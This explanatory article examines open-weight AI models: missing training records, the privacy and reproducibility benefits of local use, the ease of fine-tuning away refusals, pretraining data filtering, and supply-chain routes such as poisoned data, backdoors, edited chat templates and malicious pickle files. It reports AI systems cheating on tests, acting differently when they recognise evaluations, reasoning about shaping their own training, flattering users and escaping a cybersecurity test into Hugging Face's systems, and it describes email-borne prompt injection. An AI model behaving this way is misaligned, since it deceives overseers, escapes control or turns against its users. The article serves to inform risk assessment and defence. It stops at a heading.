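# Open-weight AI models: the risks they reduce, the risks they add, and what users cannot trace to training

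## What does a person who downloads a model receive, and what is missing?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run, inspect and change. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it over the internet. People choose open weights largely for control, because the model runs on their own machine and nobody can alter it without their knowledge. But they rarely receive the data and training history that produced the weights. If a downloaded model does something strange, its user can reproduce the behaviour, study it and even train the model not to do it, but without those records has no way to find out what in the training caused it.

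### What the weights are and how training sets them

A language model is a very large formula. It takes text in small pieces (tokens, roughly words or parts of words), turns each piece into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of multiplication and addition. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The computer picks one, adds it to the text and runs the formula again. A modest amount of code specifies the formula's structure. Nearly everything the model has learned is stored in the formula's constants, which are called weights or parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, one of the strongest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to its download page. At one byte each, they take up about 2.8 terabytes.

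Pretraining does most of the work of setting them. The weights start out random. The developer then runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and scores how well it predicts each next token. The score is a loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(next token | the text so far, θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and the loss is low when the model gave high probability to the token that came next. After each batch of text, the computer calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves it a tiny step in that direction. As this repeats over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and programming, because these help with prediction.

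Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. They often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The stages after pretraining are called post-training, and they can be large. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is the company's earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains.

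Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune them, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) lets them do so by training far fewer numbers. The weights of one layer form a grid of numbers, W. LoRA leaves W fixed and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W, so the layer now computes with W + BA. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. An add-on of rank 8 (B is 8 columns wide and A is 8 rows high) needs only 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Hobbyists share these add-ons as small separate files. They can also add BA to W permanently, and then nothing in the resulting grid marks which part was added.

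Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is an inexpensive way to pass on ability, but it adds to the training history that the downloader is missing, because the teacher had training data of its own.

A user can't understand a model just by reading its file, partly because a single weight has no meaning by itself. The same weight helps calculate answers about chemistry, French and football, and any one fact depends on a great many weights. Compiled software is also hard to read, but each instruction does one definite thing, so a patient engineer can work out what the program does.

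There is also a simpler problem, which is that training keeps the total and throws away the entries. In the plainest version of the method, the finished weights are

θ(final) = θ(start) − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

where each g is the nudge from one batch of data and η is the step size. The person who downloads the model gets the left-hand side. Endless different series of nudges would add up to the same result, much as a bank balance is consistent with any number of histories of payments.

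The weights are still useful as evidence. A user can run the model and observe its internal activity as it answers, which is far more informative than reading the weights alone. Testing a model with access to its weights and internal activity is called white-box inspection. An ordinary customer of a closed model can only do black-box inspection, which uses just inputs and outputs.

### From closed to fully open

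Models differ in how open they are, and the labels for openness are used inconsistently. The table lists what a user typically has. "Training record" here means the history of the training run: which data the developer used at which stage, what it filtered out, what it rewarded, and which intermediate versions of the model it saved.

| | Weights | Code to run it | Training code | Training data | Training record |
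|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | No | No | No | No | No |
| Open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Seldom, or in part | Seldom | Usually a technical report at most |
| Fully open model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Intermediate versions, sometimes logs |

Most of the confusion is about the middle row. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI use in science, defines a model as "open-weight" if people can download its trained parameters or run them locally. The definition does not cover the training data, the training code, the filtering or the licence. Licences vary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels the weights of DeepSeek-V3.2 as unrestricted and those of Google's Gemma 4 31B as restricted in use. Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own licence.

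Developers often publish much more than the weights. With Kimi K3, Moonshot AI also released a technical report, fast routines for the model's core calculations, a communication library and tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. These mostly help people run the model, but don't let them look up what it learned from. Marketing language can also be confusing. Amazon (2026) introduced its Ergo model as "fully open-weights", which sounds a lot like "fully open" but covers only the weights.

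A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and intermediate versions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has a somewhat lower standard for AI, asking for sufficiently detailed information about the training data. Hardly any prominent models meet even this standard. Of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none included the data recipe that this standard calls for. A Swiss public consortium has gone further, releasing a national model with its weights, data and training code.

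Training data is available for a shrinking share of model downloads. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators reviewed 2,875 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads in this sample went to models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made it available. By 2025 that share had fallen to just under 40%, while the share going to models with no disclosure at all had risen from 9.8% to 43.1%. Some of this is probably because people now download more chatbots and image generators and fewer small text classifiers, rather than because developers have become less open, but the effect on users is the same.

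Whether a developer should release weights at all is a separate question. The answer depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. How easily a downloader can train away a model's safeguards is a major factor.

### Behaviours and content that nobody told the user about

A training-time encoding is any behaviour or content that training has fixed in the weights, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition covers even the model's command of English, but the encodings that matter here are the ones a user would want to know about before relying on the model.

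Some of a model's behaviours are planted, and the developer may do this openly or half-openly. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models carry a degree of political discipline in the weights themselves at release. It is therefore present wherever the model is run. An outsider can also plant behaviours through data poisoning, which means placing examples in the training data so that the model learns a behaviour its developer did not choose. The most worrying planted behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. For example, a coding model might write sound code until a certain company's name appears in a request and leave a security hole from then on, so a tester who never typed the name would not see the flaw.

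Other behaviours arise by accident. If the people who grade a model's answers slightly prefer being told they are right, training will produce a model that flatters users, even if nobody intended it. A stranger cause is subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait of its teacher model from data that does not visibly refer to the trait.

Besides learning habits from its training text, a model memorises some of the text itself. Someone can extract this text from the weights, and it may include a stranger's phone number or a page of a novel.

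The cleanest way to test whether a behaviour traces to some part of the training data is to retrain the model in the same way without that part and see whether the behaviour disappears. Nobody is going to do that for a model with trillions of weights, so in practice a trace is a case built from evidence such as the suspicious examples, versions of the model saved before and after it was trained on them, and the instructions the developer gave its graders. Sometimes the cause is a decision about the training procedure, such as a rule for what to reward, rather than any part of the data.

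How hard it is to trace a behaviour to training data depends on how the behaviour is encoded. If the model has stored a passage, anyone who has the training data D can search for it, and that may well be enough. A backdoor from poisoned data should also trace to a fairly small set of examples S, if the investigator can find it. Accidental behaviours are harder to trace. A tendency to flatter may come from a slight bias in many thousands of examples, in which case no small S exists, and removing a large one would change much of what the model does. Even a complete training record might not satisfactorily explain such a behaviour.

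An encoding is untraceable when the user cannot link it to identified training data or to a known training decision. The term describes the user's position as much as the model, because the developer might be able to trace the same encoding quickly. Untraceable encodings are not necessarily harmful, and a downloaded model's grasp of French is one that worries no one. Users can also often guess an encoding's origin. Someone who finds that a Chinese model avoids certain political subjects has a good idea of the reason, but without the data or the training instructions they cannot confirm it or tell which other subjects were treated the same way.

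### Open-weight models in late 2026

The best open-weight models now come from China and trail closed models by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models, 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. In October, its researcher Barry reported a wider gap for cyber tasks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. People modify and republish open-weight models on a large scale. Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of the year. In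 *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) calculated that 69% of all new derivatives in February 2026 were based on a Qwen model.

The lag figures may slightly understate how far open models trail, because developers can tune their models for public tests. In Amazon's published results, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 5.5 on the coding test DeepSWE, 77.9 to 71.3. Amazon also tested both on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of Ergo's training, and on those Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 85.3.

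Few people run the largest models at home. Webster notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to operate at full capacity. Lambert and Brand found that about three quarters of downloads in their sample were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Many users also get their copy from someone other than the original developer. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Much of this repackaging is quantisation, which changes the weights slightly by storing them less precisely, so that the model fits on a smaller machine.

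All this republishing adds to the steps a user would have to trace. Lambert and Brand identified derivatives by a Hugging Face tag that gives the parent model's name but nothing about the data used to make the changes. When Longpre and colleagues took their census, more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads, so probably few people have looked closely at them. A user may download a quantised copy of somebody's fine-tune of a model that a company partly distilled from another model, and might not have the training data for any of those steps.

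## Which risks fall when users can run and change a model themselves?

Running a model locally removes the risks of depending on a company, which might read prompts, suddenly change the model or retire it. The model's own faults remain, so one that invents citations on a company's server will also invent them on a laptop. But a user who has the weights can measure the fault, look for its cause inside the model and try to remove it with further training.

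### Running a model locally or through a host

Many people who use open-weight models never download one. They send prompts to a host, a company that runs the model on its own computers and charges for access. Most people have little choice but to do this with the largest models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion weights in its main body, according to *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026). At one byte each, they take up 552 gigabytes, while a top gaming graphics card holds about 32. Using a host is cheap compared with buying enough hardware. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, priced GLM-5.3 at $1.40 per million tokens of input and $4.40 per million of output, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

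Users who run an open-weight model through a hosting company give up most of the benefits of local control. The host sees their prompts and decides which version to run, how much to compress it and what hidden instructions to put before their text. They can still leave the host, because other companies can host the same model and anyone can download it. A middle option is to rent a bare server and run their own copy there. They then control the version but have to trust the server's owner with their data.

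| | Closed model | Open-weight model through a host | Open-weight model on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the prompts | The provider | The host | The user, unless other software sends them out |
| Who can change the model | The provider | The host | The user |
| If the company drops the model | Users lose it | Users change host or download it | Nothing happens |
| Can the user see its internal activity? | No | Seldom | Yes |
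| Can the user train it further? | If the provider offers this | If the host offers this | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Faults from training | Present | Present | Present until the user finds and removes them |

### Privacy

A hosted model needs a prompt in readable form to answer it, so the company can keep a copy, which its staff may read, a court may demand or a thief may steal. When users run the model on their own machine, the prompt can stay there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this control over sensitive data among the benefits of open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) mentions two situations where it matters most: when data must stay on particular premises, and when there is no reliable internet connection. Z.ai co-wrote that framework and has an interest in the case for open weights, but this benefit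 is hard to dispute. A hospital that may not send patient notes to an outside company can still have a local model summarise them.

Running a model locally keeps conversations private only if no other software on the machine leaks them. The program that runs the model might log conversations or send data to its maker, so a cautious user will disconnect the machine from the network or watch its traffic.

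Running a model locally protects private data less when the model can use tools. Many people now use models as agents that read email, search the web and run commands. A web search sends the query out wherever the model is running. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, and an agent that follows them may forward the user's private files. Running the model locally doesn't prevent this, because the model itself has to distinguish its user's instructions from an attacker's. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the open-weight GLM-5.2 for this weakness by planting attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. For each situation, it used the most effective of 31 public attacks and counted how often the agent carried out the attacker's task.

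Running a model locally also does not improve its general conduct. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 cheating on tests and violating instructions. Running such a model offline keeps prompts from leaving the user's machine, but it does not stop the model from cheating.

### Updates and withdrawals

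Companies often change their hosted models, sometimes without notice. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could identify prime numbers. Scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A product built on the March version could have malfunctioned in June even though the business that built it had changed nothing.

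Companies also retire old models because keeping each one available costs money. A downloaded file stays as it is, and its owner can confirm this with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if even one weight changes.

Users get this benefit only if they keep the model file, because a developer can replace an open-weight model or take down its download page. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record where and when they got their copy and, if they can, to store it.

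A copy that never changes also keeps its flaws. When the provider of a closed model finds a flaw, it can repair the model for every customer at once. As Tse and colleagues note, a repair to an open-weight model only works if users choose to install it. Users can therefore avoid harmful updates but may also miss useful ones. That seems reasonable for a hospital that manages its model carefully, but less so for someone who downloaded a model two years ago and forgot about it.

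### Repeating an experiment

The retirement of closed models has affected scientists most. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to list the models in 74,029 papers on language technology published from 2018 to June 2026. It found 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of these, 71.6% used at least one version that its provider had since marked for retirement, and 34.3% used one already shut down. In the most serious cases, 1,348 papers (6.6%), every such model had been shut down, so nobody could officially re-run any of their closed-model experiments.

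In medicine, companies often retire a model within a couple of years of the paper that used it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, matched 8,931 mentions of models in article abstracts with the models' actual or planned retirement dates. In 42% of cases, the retirement date fell before publication or within two years after it. Of 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it. For work that others must be able to repeat years later, Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models and archiving the weights alongside the paper.

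Open weights solve only part of the problem, though. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) found that only five of 69 software engineering studies using commercial models were fit for a reproduction attempt. They reproduced two of the five in part and none completely. Retired models were one obstacle, but so were missing instructions and code that would not run, problems a careless researcher can cause with any model. Careful records can also preserve some work after a model becomes unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that lost four of its eight hosted model variants a month after the measurements. Much of its analysis survived because the 293 original outputs were still on file.

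Two people running identical weights may get different answers. A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so they need the same random numbers to get the same answer. Different chips and software also round calculations slightly differently, which can change a close choice between two tokens and, with it, the rest of the answer. Researchers therefore have to report the hardware, the software versions and any quantisation as well as the model's name. They would still need the training data and code to repeat the training.

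### Studying and changing what the model does

Someone with a copy of a model can test it as often as they like. To estimate how often it recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, for example, they can run n relevant prompts and count the bad answers. If there are none, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate on such prompts is below 3/n, so 3,000 prompts without a bad answer suggest a rate below one in a thousand. If there are some, they can fine-tune the model on good answers and test it again on prompts they left out of the training.

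The weakness of this procedure is that the user has to know what to look for. Clean answers about drug doses are no evidence that answers on other subjects are clean, or that the model has no backdoor triggered by a prompt the user didn't try. Customers of a closed model can also do this kind of black-box inspection, if they pay for access and follow the provider's rules. Having the weights also lets users examine the model's internals and change the model themselves.

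Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used both abilities on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They tested whether the facts were missing from the models or only left out of their answers. They wrote 90 questions on censored topics, listed over 1,500 facts that good answers might contain, and fine-tuned the models on unrelated examples of honesty. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller of the two models gave 26% of the facts before this training and 73% afterwards. The training data contained none of the facts, so they must already have been in the model.

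This is good evidence that Alibaba's training hid the knowledge rather than removing it. The exact percentages are less reliable, because other AI models supplied the list of facts and marked the answers. No method removed all the false answers. The side effects of training were also hard to predict, so a user who tries to correct one fault can easily cause another. Fine-tuning on a standard set of chat questions and answers made the models more truthful, but fine-tuning on the same questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model made them less honest.

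Researchers can also use open weights to check a method that a closed developer uses on its own models. Some models behave better when they recognise a test, which makes the results misleading. Anthropic has tried to suppress this recognition with steering vectors, patterns of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity as it runs. A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, repeated the approach on the open-weight GLM-5, in a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone. According to Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, the team also tried vectors made from unrelated material, such as where a book was placed, and these changed the rate of blackmail just as much. A change in behaviour under steering is therefore weak evidence that the model had been behaving better because it recognised the test. Outsiders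 could not have run this check on a closed model, because it requires altering the model's internal activity.

A third group of researchers needed the weights in order to change them. In *Weight-Space Programming*, AI models wrote changes directly into the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to teach it tasks such as forming the past tense. According to the paper's full title, this method can match fine-tuning. But the results depend heavily on which model writes the changes, and GLM-5.2 scored only 5.2% across six tasks in that role.

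In Apollo Research's October 2026 study, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) were reading transcripts from standard behavioural tests when they noticed that the open-weight model sometimes reasoned about how its actions might shape future models through training. They saw this in the model's written reasoning, which a host could also have supplied, so the study is not an example of a risk that falls because users can run and change a model themselves. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, in which the model had learned to think hard about what would earn a reward. Outsiders can do little more than guess without Z.ai's training record. Højmark and Newman argue that such reasoning needs study throughout training and not only in the finished model. OpenAI found similar reasoning in an internal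 model during reinforcement learning, which it could observe because it was training the model itself.

Few people can do research that requires the weights, and even specialists run short of hardware. Casademunt and colleagues chose Qwen models that fit on a single graphics processor. For three much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1, they dropped the methods that require the weights and used only prompting. But ordinary users can benefit without inspecting a model themselves, because a fault that one laboratory finds applies to every identical copy. The finding may not hold for the many quantised or fine-tuned versions.

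### Who controls the technology

If only a few companies can run capable AI, they set the price, choose who may use it and decide which languages and trades are worth serving. Open weights weaken that control because anyone with the hardware can offer the same model or adapt it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists lower market concentration among the benefits. MIT researcher Casper argues in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that open weights spread power and influence, and that it is hard to overstate how beneficial this is.

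Evidence from science suggests that the spread is real but uneven. Dong and colleagues measured how unequally research institutions shared the use of each kind of model, using the Gini index, which runs from 0, when all institutions use it equally, towards 1, when a single institution accounts for all the use. In 2026, closed models and open models of up to 10 billion weights both scored 0.82 to 0.83. Open models above 70 billion weights scored 0.90, so their use was more concentrated than that of closed models. Countries whose papers used open-weight models ten percentage points more had a GDP per person 20 to 33% higher, while the use of closed models had the weakest link with wealth. This is only a correlation, but an obvious explanation is that a paid online service doesn't require customers to buy hardware.

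Control over making the models has spread much less than control over running them. Dong and colleagues counted 22,883 papers that used open-weight models, and 15,126 of them used one of Meta's. Developers also decide whether, when and on what terms to release a model. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights at launch because of cybersecurity risk, and they were due about two weeks later. Once the weights were out, the company had little say over who had them, because anyone can download a copy without asking permission. The download page for *GLM-5.3* shows 442,064 downloads. A developer can't take back a released model but can keep the next one closed, which would leave users with a model that grows steadily more out of date.

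## Which risks does releasing the weights add?

Users who can change a model to correct its faults can also remove its safeguards. People misuse closed models too, often through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. But the developer of a closed model can block the prompt, close the account or repair the model. A developer that has released the weights can't do any of this for downloaded copies.

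### Removing the safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and on their own services they also run separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the filters out. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the company's first open-weight language models since 2019, warns that businesses may need to add safeguards to match the protection in OpenAI's hosted products. Filters are still worth releasing, because most people who download a model don't want to misuse it, and Tse and colleagues point out that filters help prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated attackers.

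Refusals are harder to remove, because they are trained into the weights. But refusal training mostly leaves the model's knowledge in place. A model trained to refuse questions about poisons still retains the chemistry it learned in pretraining, and an attacker needs only a little further training to remove the refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss. Their modified version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

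Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training, for example by making a finished model forget dangerous facts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews these attempts. Designers often report that their defences withstand thousands of training examples. But when other teams attacked the defences, even the best lasted only several hundred steps (weight updates) of fine-tuning.

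Users can also remove a safeguard by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. When they fine-tuned protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the safeguard soon stopped working. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could lose a safeguard in the same way without noticing.

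Although most people could not deliberately strip a model's safeguards themselves, Tse and colleagues note that one skilled team can do it and publish the result for anyone to download. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### Monitoring and recall

A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse in their prompts and ban offenders. Running a model locally hides a fraudster's scam emails from the developer as well as a hospital's patient notes. Hosts can also add a hidden watermark to text or images to show that AI made them, but someone with the weights can switch the watermark off or remove it with further training.

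This leaves developers with indirect evidence, such as abuse of similar hosted models and modified copies that people share publicly. A low number of reported harms from an open-weight model is therefore only weak evidence that little harm has happened.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to show why it is hard to recall a model once its weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. That August it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was getting over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked download sites to delete the old one, but every existing copy would have kept working. OpenAI acknowledges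 in its model card that it cannot revoke access after release.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes deleting a model's download page as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though determined ones can still find a copy elsewhere.

All this makes testing before release more important for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The tests also need to cover what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

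### Marginal risk

How much risk a release adds depends on what a malicious person could do without it. Someone who can already find instructions with a search engine gains little from a model that recites them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) proposes judging open models by this added, or marginal, risk. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same idea in a report that year, which advised the government to monitor open weights rather than restrict them immediately.

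The gpt-oss tests show how a developer can estimate marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the result with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

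In biology, the modified gpt-oss generally did best among the open-weight models, but it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four internal tests, by one point. On most of these tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss beat o3, and every model failed all the simulated network attacks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small, and OpenAI released the model.

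OpenAI had an interest in that answer, but the comparison was biased against it in one way. The team did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them.

A more serious problem is that the baseline moves. Let R₀ be the risk before any release and Rₖ the risk after release number k. The marginal risk of that release is

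mₖ = Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁

and the marginal risks of n releases add up to

m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ = Rₙ − R₀

Each mₖ can be small enough to approve while the total becomes unacceptable. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5%, together they raise it by 63%. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound like this, and Wallace and colleagues say developers should also consider absolute risk.

Tse and colleagues, writing later in 2026, still use marginal risk to guide how much testing a release needs. A model well below the best closed models would get a light check, and one that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing. But they want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody controls how they use it.

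The small marginal risk of gpt-oss is weak evidence about the risk from models of late 2026. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The best open-weight models now trail closed ones by only months on general tests, so some may well have reached that level. General scores are only a rough guide to ability in biology, however.

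### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

A safeguard should be harder to remove if the model never learned the dangerous material. Developers can try to prevent that learning by filtering the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on biological threats, using fairly harmless scientific knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. A milder version used a small AI classifier in the last stage of training to keep some harmless documents that had been flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

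The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. When the test did not show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as much as defences added after pretraining could withstand.

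Filtering training data seems to work better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They removed individual medical tokens and kept the rest of each document. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

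Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by repeatedly training the model during pretraining to get worse at the unwanted subject. To undo this defence in a model of one billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

These multiples are large, but the sums of money are small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable data could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of protein-sequence models. Their largest model, with 3 billion weights, became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but stayed about as good on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored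 the lost performance for about $80.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more training steps would cost an attacker very little. They think the main obstacle may be finding good data, and note that the dataset they used as a stand-in and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Their view is plausible for knowledge that few people have, but less so for anything already in a public collection.

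Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, their filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences they tested stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with such passages.

The result for gpt-oss was much weaker. OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini not to refuse, then compared them. o4-mini is a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. They expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology, but its scores were in line with its general ability. One possible reason is that half of a very large collection still repeats most of the important facts. The comparison is rough because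 the two models may differ in other ways.

Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of a filter probably matter a great deal, but that filters are hard to compare because developers often don't report how much data they removed. Without such details, someone who downloads gpt-oss and finds a gap in its knowledge of biology cannot tell whether OpenAI removed the relevant text or the model failed to learn it.

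The evidence so far suggests that filtering is best at removing precise knowledge, such as a field of science. It has been less successful against general tendencies, such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model doesn't need particular facts to behave badly. If they are right, filtering will probably do little to prevent habits such as flattering users.

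### Who bears the risk

Misuse mostly harms people who never chose to use the model. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The victims had no part in releasing or downloading those models. The same would be true of people who fell ill in a biological attack. Bengio and colleagues write that it is unclear who should be held accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

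A hidden behaviour usually harms the user first. If a coding model leaves security holes in a company's software, the company suffers the break-in, although its customers may suffer later. The company therefore has a good reason to look for the flaw, and having the weights helps. Someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to keep its safeguards working, and the eventual victims can't test a model they have never heard of.

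The freedom to modify and republish a model can also harm ordinary users, because somebody may have altered the copy they download.

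## How do hidden behaviours get into released models, and have any been found?

Many people can affect what a model does before someone alters and republishes it. Website authors, contractors, the developer's staff and the makers of other models may all have influenced the weights, and the user has usually heard only of the developer. Testers have found undisclosed behaviours in widely used models. The most worrying reports are of Chinese coding models that write less secure software for customers the Chinese government dislikes, but the testers haven't shown that anyone planted these behaviours.

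### From a web page to the user's disk

A hidden behaviour can first enter a model through its pretraining data. Developers gather most of this text from the public web, and there is too much of it for anyone to read, so an outsider can publish a page and wait for a developer to collect it.

Hidden behaviours can next enter during the developer's own tuning. Tuning datasets are much smaller, and outside contractors often write the examples or grade the answers, so a single dishonest contractor could have some influence. The developer also deliberately shapes the model's behaviour at this stage, for example by choosing which political subjects it should avoid. Training on another model's outputs may also pass on that model's habits, sometimes through data that never mentions them.

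After release, other people fine-tune the model, merge it with other models or quantise it, and any of them can add a hidden behaviour by accident or on purpose. A user can check an exact copy against the developer's checksum, but not a quantised one. Hidden behaviours can also come from LoRA add-ons. Someone might test a model thoroughly and then load an add-on that a stranger trained on unknown data.

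A model download includes files besides the weights. One is the chat template, which arranges the user's message and any standing instructions into the form the model expects. Someone who edits the template can add a hidden instruction to every conversation without changing the weights. Some models also come with code that runs on the user's computer.

Model weights saved in an older file format called pickle can include commands that the computer runs when it opens the file, so an attacker may control the machine before the model produces any output. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about a hundred models on Hugging Face that carried malicious code, although some may have been researchers' experiments. In 2025 another company, ReversingLabs, found two more that the site's scanner had failed to flag. A newer format, safetensors, prevents this kind of attack by storing only numbers,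 but it doesn't protect against bad behaviour encoded in the numbers themselves.

The download site is another weak point. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that in the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. An intruder who could replace a model file might also be able to replace the checksum next to it, so it is safer to get the checksum from another source.

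### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

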